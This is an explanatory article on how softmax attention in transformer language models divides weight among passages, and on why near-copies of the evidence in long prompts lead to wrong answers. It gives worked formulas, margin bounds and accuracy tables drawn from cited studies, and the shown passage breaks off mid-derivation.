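# Softmax attention as a competition for weight: how near-copies of the evidence lead transformer models to wrong answers

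## What does softmax attention compute, and why do passages compete for weight?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its characteristic operation is attention, which carries information from one place in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It used the softmax formula to set how much each place contributes, as most language models still do. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, so one place can get a larger share only if other places get less.

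Several research groups use this arithmetic to explain a familiar error. A long prompt contains the passage with the correct answer, but the model answers from another passage that looks much like it. According to their explanation, the similar passages take weight that the correct one needed.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A four-digit number is five tokens in the Qwen and SmolLM2 models and three in OLMo and Llama (Liu, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

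Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so every position in the text carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. This sum is called the residual stream. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that this addition lets attention in a late layer recover what a much earlier layer wrote at some position. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position.

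Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, and a large model today has hundreds or thousands in all. Attention is the only operation that mixes information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). So when a model copies an answer from its prompt, the answer has to pass through attention heads.

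An attention head computes queries, keys and values by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The query comes from the position that receives information. Each position that can supply information has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which is the content it passes on. In a language model, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the residual streams at these positions, determining which positions are relevant, gathering their information and writing the result to the current stream.

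### The formula on three tokens

Take one head at one position, with query $q$, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the key and value of token $j$. Let $d$ be the number of entries in the query and in each key. The attention score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where the dot product $q \cdot k_j$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave softmax with almost no gradient, the signal from which a network learns. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

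$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Many papers call $s_j$ a logit, and some use "attention score" for $w_j$, which invites confusion.

Liu hides sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long prompts and then asks for the code. To see what the formula does, suppose a prompt contains that sentence, another that gives the secret code of the lake as 7350, and some text about the weather. The river sentence is the evidence, the passage that contains the correct answer. Any passage that does not support the correct answer is a distractor. The lake sentence is a near-copy, a troublesome kind of distractor that closely resembles the evidence in wording, format or subject. If it gave 7350 as the code of the *river*, it would also be a rival statement, a near-copy that gives a different value for the thing the question asks about. The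 weather text is neutral filler, which lengthens the prompt and resembles neither the question nor the evidence.

Suppose each passage contributes a single token and the query at the end of the question is (2, 2, 0, 0). We can read the first entry as "secret code" and the second as "river", though the entries of real vectors rarely have such clear meanings. The query has four entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2.

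| Token | Key | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4821, in the evidence | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.72 |
| 7350, in the near-copy | (2, 1, 0, 2) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| "rain", in the filler | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Adding 100 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because each exponential grows by the same factor, $e^{100}$, which cancels in the fraction. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so a head cannot give the evidence more weight by raising every score equally. The difference that matters most for this account is the margin, which is the evidence's score minus a competitor's. The ratio of the two weights is $e$ raised to the margin. The margin over the near-copy is 1 here, so the evidence has about 2.7 times the near-copy's weight. Multiplying all scores by a constant does change the weights. Doubling them doubles the margin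 and raises the evidence's weight to 0.88.

Because the weights sum to one, the evidence can lose weight even when its score stays the same. With its score fixed at 4, the token 4821 would have a weight of 0.98 without the lake sentence. Adding that near-copy lowers the weight to 0.72, and if the near-copy's score rose from 3 to 4, the two would have 0.50 each. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) uses the general rule that adding a key can only lower the weights of the keys already there.

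When the score of token $j$ rises slightly, the weight of any other token $i$ falls at the rate $w_i w_j$, in proportion to the weight it already has. In the example, if the near-copy's score rises slightly, about 98% of the weight it gains comes from the evidence and the rest from the word "rain". "Competition" here means only this transfer of weight. It results from dividing by the sum, and other formulas lack it. A sigmoid, for instance, turns each score into a weight without reference to the others. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) tried sigmoid weights because, in tasks such as answering questions about images, the weights on different objects need not compete.

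### Close in key space

It is tempting to say that a near-copy takes weight because it is similar to the evidence. That is loose, since the head never compares the two passages. It compares each key with the query, and the margin between the evidence $E$ and a competitor $C$ is

$$s_E - s_C = \frac{q \cdot (k_E - k_C)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Two keys get similar scores when the difference between them has little or no component along the query. The query in the example has zeros in its third and fourth places, so a key's entries there don't affect its score. A key of (3, 1, 9, −5) would therefore also score 4 and tie with the evidence, however different the two keys are otherwise.

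A dot product also equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them. A token can therefore score high because its key is long or because its key points in nearly the same direction as the query. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, separated the two factors in LLaMA3-8B. The first token of a text typically had the highest score, even though its key was much shorter than those of other tokens, because its key pointed in a direction closer to the query's.

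The score also depends on position. Llama models and many others use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their tokens' positions. The score therefore varies with the distance between them, and the same sentence can score differently in two places. The preceding text matters too, because a head computes its keys from the residual stream, and by the middle layers the stream at a token holds a good deal of information from earlier text. Two sentences with identical words can therefore have different keys if different paragraphs precede them.

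So how alike two texts look to a reader doesn't determine how similar their keys are. Scores also depend on the head. A head whose query and key matrices respond to the format "the secret code of the … is" would score the river and the lake about equally, while one that responds to the noun could give them very different scores. Because training shapes those matrices, the scores have to be measured inside the model and can't be inferred from the wording. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features, the meaningful components of a model's internal vectors. In principle, such a method could identify which shared features give a near-copy of the evidence a high score.

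### What the weights are applied to

Weights affect the head's output only through the values they multiply. In this example, the token 4821 has the value (1, 0), the token 7350 has (0, 1), and "rain" has (0, 0), where the first entry represents support for the right code and the second represents support for the wrong one. With the weights in the table, the head outputs (0.72, 0.27). This is a mixture of support for the two codes, not a number between 4821 and 7350. Later steps in the network, called the readout, still have to turn it into one answer.

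Suppose instead that the second sentence were a correct duplicate of the evidence, with the same score of 4 and the same value. The weight on the original sentence would still fall from 0.98 to 0.50, but the head would output (0.99, 0), slightly better than before, because the two sentences' contributions add up. A wrong near-copy with the same score produces the same weights but an output of (0.50, 0.50), because its value is different.

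Ran-Milo notes that writing an entire input twice in a row halves every weight but leaves the average unchanged. A drop in one passage's weight may therefore be harmless, depending on where the weight went. So it helps to work with attention mass, the sum of the weights over all the tokens of a passage, and to include every passage that supports the correct answer.

When they introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging reduces the network's "effective resolution". They used multiple heads partly to counteract this, since different heads can retrieve information from different places. This helps with near-copies only if the heads that retrieve the answer can distinguish them from the evidence.

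### Retrieval heads

Few heads do that fetching. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which they hid one sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. Each time the model produced a token of the needle, they checked whether each head's largest weight fell on that same token within the needle. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens for which it did. They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and classed heads that scored above 0.1 as retrieval heads.

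Only about 3 to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads in every model family the researchers examined. When they masked the top 50, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, whereas masking random heads did much less harm. Masking retrieval heads also cut a model's performance on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. This is good evidence that copying from the prompt depends on a small set of heads. It also explains why averages over all heads are a poor indicator of whether a model has located the evidence.

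Wu and colleagues also sorted the failures. In some, the model recovered only part of the needle, and in others it made up a sentence. In a third group, which they called wrong extraction, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. An error caused by a near-copy should look like this. But their haystacks were unrelated to the needle, so hardly anything competed with it when they selected the heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps the definition and the unrelated haystack.

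Other researchers choose the heads differently, so two findings about "retrieval heads" may concern different heads. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses the 1 to 2% of heads with the highest average score from the question's words to the evidence. Liu uses the eight heads that place the most attention mass on the evidence when the prompt contains little else.

### Attention sinks

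Attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text matches the query. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the spare weight collects on the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are, and named these tokens attention sinks. When they dropped the earliest tokens from the memory of Llama-2-13B during a long text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, rose to 5,158. Keeping four of them held it at 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' meaning hardly mattered.

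In a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention went to the first token. This attention adds little content because the first token's value vector tends to be very short. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the first token and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

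Ran-Milo proved that for one simple task of this on-and-off kind, a single-layer softmax model must place nearly all its weight on the first token whenever it should output nothing. A model with ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to a fixed total, can solve the same task without a sink. Gu and colleagues had already found that sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews recent work suggesting that sinks may carry some information, so calling them empty is an approximation.

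Sinks make competition between passages harder to measure. Suppose a head has 0.80 of its weight on the sink and 0.20 on the evidence, and a wrong near-copy arrives with the same score as the evidence. The new weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The evidence has lost only a sixth of its attention mass, whereas without a sink it would have lost half. But if the sink's value is close to zero, the content the head passes on is half wrong in both cases. The evidence can therefore lose only a little attention mass even when a near-copy has equal weight. Liu, for example, includes the sink when measuring attention mass.

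### Where near-copies gather, and how the idea arose

Near-copies matter in practice because much of the text in a prompt is often related. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks through a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The program selects passages that resemble the question, so those that lack the answer are likely to resemble the one that has it. Gao and colleagues also describe AI agents that search repeatedly and can accumulate more than 100,000 tokens, including misleading documents, before they answer.

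The idea that such passages distract attention goes back to *Focused Transformer* (Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to give a model access to many documents at once, so they measured how one layer divided its attention between earlier text in the current document and text from other documents. With $d$ documents available, the current one received about $1/d$ of the attention mass, the same as under an even split. With 64 documents, that is less than 2%. They called this the distraction issue and attributed it to training on one document at a time, which does not teach the model to separate the keys of different documents. Keys with relevant values therefore overlap with keys with irrelevant ones. They addressed this by mixing in keys from other documents during training.

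Liu credits them with first describing the problem, but they did not study near-copies. Their other documents were unrelated to the current one and received attention because the layer failed to distinguish between documents at all. The newer account supposes that heads give unrelated text little weight but fail to do so for text that resembles the evidence. Liu explains the difference using the softmax formula, in which a thousand dissimilar tokens add little to the denominator, while a handful of near-copies can halve the evidence's share of the weight.

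Written out, the account is a chain of three claims:

1. In the heads that fetch the answer, near-copies receive attention scores close to that of the evidence.
2. Their scores lower the attention mass on the evidence.
3. The loss of attention mass causes the wrong answer.

These claims need different kinds of support. Whether near-copies score high depends on the trained model. If they do score high, the loss of attention mass follows from the softmax formula, and only its size is uncertain. The claim that this loss causes wrong answers is the most open to doubt, because the readout could still recover the right answer after attention mass falls, or a near-copy could lower attention mass and cause the error by separate routes. Liu measured attention and error in the same trials and calls the resulting evidence predictive, not causal. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working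 Memory* (2026), Gong found that when models missed a true match in a memory task, the heads that mattered had usually put their weight on the right item.

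## How large a lead does the evidence need to keep its weight?

The softmax formula answers this exactly for any set of scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the evidence's weight by $e^{s_E}$ leaves only margins, with $m_j = s_E - s_j$ for each competing token $j$:

$$w_E = \frac{e^{s_E}}{e^{s_E} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j}}$$

A competitor that ties with the evidence adds 1 to the sum. One at margin 1 adds 0.37, and one at margin 10 adds 0.000045. The evidence gets more than half the weight when the sum is below 1.

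### A thousand filler tokens and a few near-copies

In this example, a head scores the evidence 10 above each of 1,000 filler tokens but only 0.5 above each near-copy. As before, each passage counts as one token.

| Competitors | Sum of $e^{-m}$ | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and 1 near-copy | 0.652 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and 2 near-copies | 1.258 | 0.44 |
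| 1,000 filler tokens and 5 near-copies | 3.078 | 0.25 |
| 14,360 filler tokens | 0.652 | 0.61 |

Here, one near-copy reduces the evidence's attention weight as much as about 13,360 extra filler tokens would, because its score is 9.5 higher than a filler token's and $e^{9.5} \approx 13{,}360$. The first near-copy lowers the evidence's weight by 35 percentage points, the second by 16, and the fifth by only about 4.

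These figures depend heavily on the margin. A near-copy that scored 3 below the evidence would add 0.05 to the sum, about as much as the thousand filler tokens together, and the evidence would keep 91% of the weight. A passage on the same subject as the evidence therefore does little harm if the head scores it a few units lower.

With five near-copies, the evidence still has the largest single weight, 0.25 against 0.15 for each copy. If the copies give five different codes, the correct code still has the most support in the head's output. If they all give the same wrong code, that code has three times the support of the right one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, describe this case for facts that change during a conversation, where a fact's old values compete with its current one. They analyse a one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal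 to its attention weight. The old values can have a higher combined probability than the current one even though each scores below it. If all $k$ old values score lower by the same margin $m$, this happens once $k$ exceeds $e^m$. It takes two old values at a margin of 0.5, and eight at a margin of 2.

The sum also includes the attention sink. A sink passes on little content, so the evidence's share of the remaining weight is often more useful than its share of the total.

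### A guarantee against any set of competitors

Suppose we know only that there are $K$ competitors and that each trails the evidence by at least $m$. The worst case is that all of them trail by exactly $m$, which makes the sum $Ke^{-m}$. The evidence is then certain to keep a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$m \geq \log\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where the logarithm is natural. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove this and call it the logarithmic margin requirement. A guaranteed weight of 90% takes a margin of about 9.1 against a thousand competitors and 16 against a million. Each tenfold increase in their number adds 2.3.

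The condition is sufficient for any set of competitors but necessary only when all of them are at the same distance, so "requirement" is a strong word for it. For example, in the table above, the evidence keeps 61% of the weight even though its smallest margin is 0.5.

The evidence needs a growing lead to keep its weight when the number of close competitors grows with the text. Bansal and colleagues show this in a second lemma: if $c$ competitors score within $\Delta$ of the evidence, its weight is at most $1/(1 + ce^{-\Delta})$. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a prompt score within 3 of the evidence. The evidence can then have at most 17% of the weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 2% in one of 100,000. The limit falls only because the longer prompt contains more close competitors. If their number stayed at 100, the limit would stay at 17% however long the prompt became.

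Their own tests do not separate the effect of longer text from the effect of more near-copies. They planted one bug in a code repository, or one error in a log of bank transactions, and left it unchanged while they lengthened the surrounding text. Accuracy fell sharply in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But lines of code resemble one another, and log entries share a format, so the longer prompts also contained more near-copies.

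The same paper extends the argument to models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. When a head at one of these new positions attends to the prompt, the evidence's share of the head's output is at most the head's weight on the evidence. Extra reasoning therefore helps only if at least one of these positions puts substantial weight on the evidence. This is possible because each new position has its own query, and so its own margins, but the fixed parameters don't guarantee it.

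### Why bounded scores must disperse

Could a model simply learn margins so large that length never matters? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that it cannot do so for texts of unlimited length. If every score lies between a lowest value and a highest value that differ by $\delta$, called the spread, then with $n$ tokens every weight satisfies

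$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \leq w_j \leq \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

The upper limit comes from placing one token at the top of the range and using the bottom of the range for every term in the denominator. With $\delta$ fixed, both limits shrink in proportion to $1/n$. This spreading of weight over more tokens is called dispersion.

Their main theorem shows that a transformer's scores are bounded. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter its first layer come from a finite set. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another such region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which stay within the region that contains the vectors it averages. At every layer, the queries, the keys and their dot products therefore stay within limits that do not depend on the length of the text. For any threshold, however small, every token's weight falls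 below it once the text is long enough. Rotary position codes don't change this, because rotating a vector preserves its magnitude.

How soon this matters depends on the spread. The researchers gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread in every head. It averaged 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model, with a range of 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model, with a range of 0.09 to 32.74. In a text of that length, a head with the average spread can give a single token at most about 7% of its weight. But a head with a spread of 14.78 could keep 90% on one token until the text reached about 290,000 tokens, and a head with a spread of 32.74 could do so in texts far longer than any real prompt.

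These are best cases, because they assume every other token scores at the bottom of the range, and in many heads the sink gets the top score, not the evidence. Still, they suggest that the sharpest heads can keep weight on the evidence at practical lengths when the other tokens are neutral filler. If those heads give the evidence little weight, the more likely reason is that some competing tokens score well above the bottom of the range.

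The accompanying experiment isolates dispersion less cleanly than the theorem does. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head, on sets of at most 16 items, to find the item with the highest priority and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. However, they drew the priorities at random between 0 and 1, so the top two are closer in larger sets. The average gap between them is $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ items, or 0.06 with 16 and 0.00006 with 16,384. The decline therefore reflects both dispersion and closer near-copies.

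A small weight on the evidence need not lead to a wrong answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built transformers by hand that solve two tasks exactly: deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, and deciding whether its first symbol is a one. The second task depends only on the first symbol, whose influence shrinks as the string grows. The models still choose the right answer, but with less and less confidence. Their cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability they give the right answer, approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for a coin toss.

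Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can enlarge the faint difference again. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Layer normalisation with this constant lowered the cross-entropy, which still grew with length. Length had no effect when the constant was removed. This remedy works in the readout without sharpening attention, and it fails once the difference is too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent. Veličković and colleagues use the same limit of precision to prove that a sufficiently long input must cause an error.

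Dispersion also appears in pretrained models at modest lengths. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. The fact's tokens dropped in the ranking by attention weight and lost attention mass, and the average loss on the answer rose in all four models tested. The researchers also measured how many of the highest-weighted tokens every head had to keep for the answer to stay almost as good as with full attention. This number grew substantially in several models, but less, and unevenly, in Qwen. Part of this requirement comes from the discarded weight itself, since far fewer tokens could suffice when the retained weights were rescaled to sum to one. So some of the effect of losing attention mass to background text is to weaken the signal rather than make it wrong.

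### The highest of many random scores

Dispersion concerns the combined weight of many tokens. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) consider the danger that, with enough distractors, a single one may score as high as the evidence by chance. Their theorem rests on four assumptions.

- One item in the prompt is decisive, and its score never exceeds a fixed limit $\gamma$.
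- The $N$ distractors have independent scores, all drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- Softmax converts the scores into weights, after dividing them by a temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the standard formula.
- If the evidence's weight falls below a threshold $\rho$, the model is right with a probability of at most $a_0$, such as the accuracy of guessing.

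The proof needs only one strong distractor. Let $b = \gamma + \tau\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If any distractor scores $b$ or more, then that distractor alone pushes the evidence's weight down to $\rho$ or lower, even before the others count. The probability that a single distractor stays below $b$ is $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Because the scores are independent, the probability that all $N$ stay below it is that number to the power $N$. When some distractor does reach $b$, accuracy is at most $a_0$, so overall accuracy $A_N$ satisfies

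$$A_N \leq a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

If the threshold is one half, so that $b = \gamma$, and the evidence scores four standard deviations above the average distractor, there is a 97% chance that none of 1,000 distractors scores as high as the evidence. With 100,000 distractors, the chance falls to 4%. To hold accuracy at a fixed level above $a_0$, the evidence's lead over the average distractor must grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is roughly how far the highest of $N$ Gaussian scores lies above their mean. This lead differs from a margin, which is measured from the closest competitor.

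Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the evidence keeps its weight, because the proof covers only the strongest distractor. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that the rest provide "a second, cumulative failure route". For Gaussian scores with $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the average of $e^{s}$ is $e^{1/2}$, so the distractors together add about $1.65N$ to the denominator. The evidence therefore needs a lead of $\log N + 0.5$ to hold even half the weight.

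| Distractors $N$ | Lead of $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | Evidence's weight at that lead | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.4% | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 0.07% | 12.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 0.01% | 14.3 |

At the lead the theorem requires, the evidence roughly ties with the best distractor and has almost no weight. Ordinary random distractors therefore require the same logarithmic growth in the lead that Bansal and colleagues found for the worst case. But once the spread of scores, $\sigma$, exceeds about $\sqrt{2\log N}$, or 3.7 for a thousand distractors, the few highest-scoring distractors supply most of the sum, and the lead needed to match the best distractor is nearly the lead needed to keep weight against all of them.

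The theorem cannot support the claim that lost weight causes wrong answers, because its fourth assumption already contains that claim. Ghaffari and colleagues define $N$ as the "effective" number of distractors, meaning those with a real chance of scoring near the evidence, rather than as the length of the prompt. This definition makes the theorem relevant to near-copies but also hard to refute, because a long prompt that causes no errors may contain few effective distractors.

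The model also has only one retrieval step, whereas a real transformer has many. Gong trained small transformers on the memory task and found that imprecise attention limited performance with one attention layer but not with two.

### Are real attention scores Gaussian?

Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences and ran ten trials at each size. For every head, they added up the attention weights from the position where the answer begins to each distractor sentence, took the logarithm of each sum, and standardised the results. These values are sentence-level stand-ins for attention scores.

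The scores were not independent Gaussian draws. In Gemma, the distribution had far more extreme values than a Gaussian, and the excess grew with the number of sentences. In Llama, the excess shrank as the number of sentences grew but did not disappear. The scores of neighbouring sentences were clearly correlated at 100 sentences in both models, and already at 50 in Llama. Position alone also affected attention. In Gemma with 100 sentences, attention changed abruptly at one point in the prompt, which fits the model's design, because some of its layers attend only to a window of recent text.

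Even so, the highest distractor score in each trial was close to the predicted scale at most sizes. The second row of this table gives the exact average for truly independent Gaussian scores.

| Mean of the highest standardised score | 20 sentences | 50 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted scale, $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | 2.45 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| Independent Gaussians, exact | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
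| Gemma-3-4B | 2.31 | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.29 | 2.63 | 2.96 |

Llama's maxima are 93 to 97% of the predicted scale. Gemma's are close to it at 20 and 100 sentences but far above it at 50. The agreement is partly luck. The formula $\sqrt{2\log N}$ is accurate only for very large $N$ and overestimates the Gaussian maximum at these sizes by more than half a standard deviation. The measured maxima also exceed the exact Gaussian values, by about 0.4 or more, as expected from distributions with more extreme values, and this brings them close to the formula's values. Llama's growth fits better, with its maxima rising by 0.67 between 20 and 100 sentences, compared with 0.64 for exact Gaussians.

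A range of 20 to 100 sentences is also too narrow to confirm a law about long prompts. The measurements describe the distractors' highest scores, but an error depends on how far the evidence's score exceeds them. Gemma answered all 30 of these trials correctly, so the highest scores caused no wrong answers when the distractors were generic filler.

### Position codes can reverse a margin

So far the margin between two tokens has been a fixed number. In models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), it changes with distance. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed, so the attention score is a sum of waves:

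$$s(t) = \sum_n a_n \cos(t\,\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

Here $t$ is the distance between query and key, $\omega_n$ is the rotation speed of pair $n$, and the content of the two tokens determines the height $a_n$ and the phase $\varphi_n$. The margin between two keys at the same distance is the difference between two such sums, so it is also a sum of waves. Suppose the margin is the sum of a nearly constant part of 0.6 and a fast wave, $\cos t$. The margin is 1.6 at distance 0 but −0.39 at distance 3, and the key that should score higher scores lower at about 30% of distances.

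Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) show in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that a key that outscores an alternative at one position may score lower at another, and that the probability of this failure approaches 0.5 as the text grows without limit. The preference for nearby tokens over distant ones fails at the same rate. They also prove that a score can stay exactly the same when a token moves to another position, or when a different token replaces it. Intuitively, the probability approaches 0.5 because even slow waves complete many turns over a long enough text, so the margin has no constant part left and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

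The speeds depend on a setting called the base. A larger base slows the rotations, which protects the ranking of tokens by content but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Du and colleagues prove that no base preserves both, and in their experiments multiple heads and layers did not overcome the problem. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) had already shown the content side of this trade-off. It derived a minimum base for each context length and found that a model with too small a base can still predict text well while losing the ability to retrieve information from far back.

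For real prompts, the limit is less severe than "no better than chance" suggests. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) calculates how fast each pair rotates under Llama 3's settings, with 64 pairs and a base of 500,000. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. If a margin depended entirely on the slowest pair and started at its peak, it would keep its sign for about 640,000 tokens. A trained head can therefore preserve a content preference by relying on slow pairs, but it then barely distinguishes one position from the next.

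Wu, Du and Peng therefore drop the earlier assumption that all pairs contribute about equally and work with queries and keys taken from trained models. They derive a length beyond which a given margin in a single head can't be both stable and sensitive to position, though the result holds only under specific conditions on the text length and the error allowed. They then rank 49 task settings in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by the relative prominence of two weaknesses, reversed margins and confusion between neighbouring positions. Reversed margins are more prominent in reasoning tasks, while confusion between positions is more prominent in retrieval among several keys, the task closest to the river and the lake. Because the ranking is relative, it doesn't show that reversals are rare in retrieval, but it gives little reason to blame most near-copy errors on them.

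Position matters most when content gives neither statement a higher score. In the one-layer model of Guo and colleagues, the current and old values of a fact can share the same content key. The difference between their scores then reduces to a sum of sine terms in the two distances, which can favour either value. Real keys also carry information from the preceding text, so two rival statements rarely tie exactly. The closer they are to a tie, the more the choice between them depends on their positions in the prompt.

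## How much harm do a few related passages do in a long text?

In the worked example with a thousand filler tokens, the first near-copy took about as much weight from the evidence as the next four together. If accuracy follows attention weight, adding the first few related passages to a long prompt should lower a real model's accuracy a lot, and adding more should lower it only a little further. Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping a prompt's length fixed and changing what filled it.

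They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where one passage can supply the answer, and from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts. Each prompt contained the evidence and enough distractors to reach a length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some distractors were filler that repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, and others were random Wikipedia passages. The related passages were Wikipedia texts that ranked highly for the question under BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find and discard any related passages that contained the answer. Every distractor had roughly 100 to 150 tokens, so a 128,000-token prompt held about a thousand of them, and 1% means about ten passages.

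The researchers mixed related passages with either filler or random passages, shuffled them, and asked 200 questions in each setting. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. A manual check of 400 answers found 17 that it had wrongly rejected.

### The accuracy curves

These are the accuracies (%) on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with filler making up the rest of the prompt.

| Share of related passages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
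|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Each cell has 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the first related passages clearly do more harm per passage than later ones. Llama lost 14.5 points to the first hundred or so and 10.5 to the next nine hundred. Replacing nine-tenths of the passages in a prompt full of related ones with filler would therefore recover less than half of the loss.

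Gao and colleagues summarise each curve with a drop ratio, the accuracy lost between 0% and 10% divided by the accuracy lost between 0% and 100%. A straight line would give 0.1. They report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, but the figures in their accuracy table give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. At this length, with filler, the ratios for all four models they tested range from 0.22 (Qwen3-Next-80B on PopQA) to about 1 (Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA), so every curve falls faster at the start than a straight line would.

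The pattern doesn't reliably appear in short prompts. At 4,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions was 89.5% when 10% of the distractors (about three passages) were related, and 89.0% when all of them were filler.

### Why the formula produces a bend

The argument from softmax is short. Let the evidence have $T_E$ tokens and the distractors $T_D$ tokens in total, of which a share $p$ belongs to related passages and the rest to filler. Let $m_r$ be the evidence's margin over related passages and $m_f$ its margin over filler. Leaving out the question and the attention sink, the attention mass on the evidence is

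$$M(p) = \frac{T_E}{T_E + T_D\left[(1-p)\,e^{-m_f} + p\,e^{-m_r}\right]}$$

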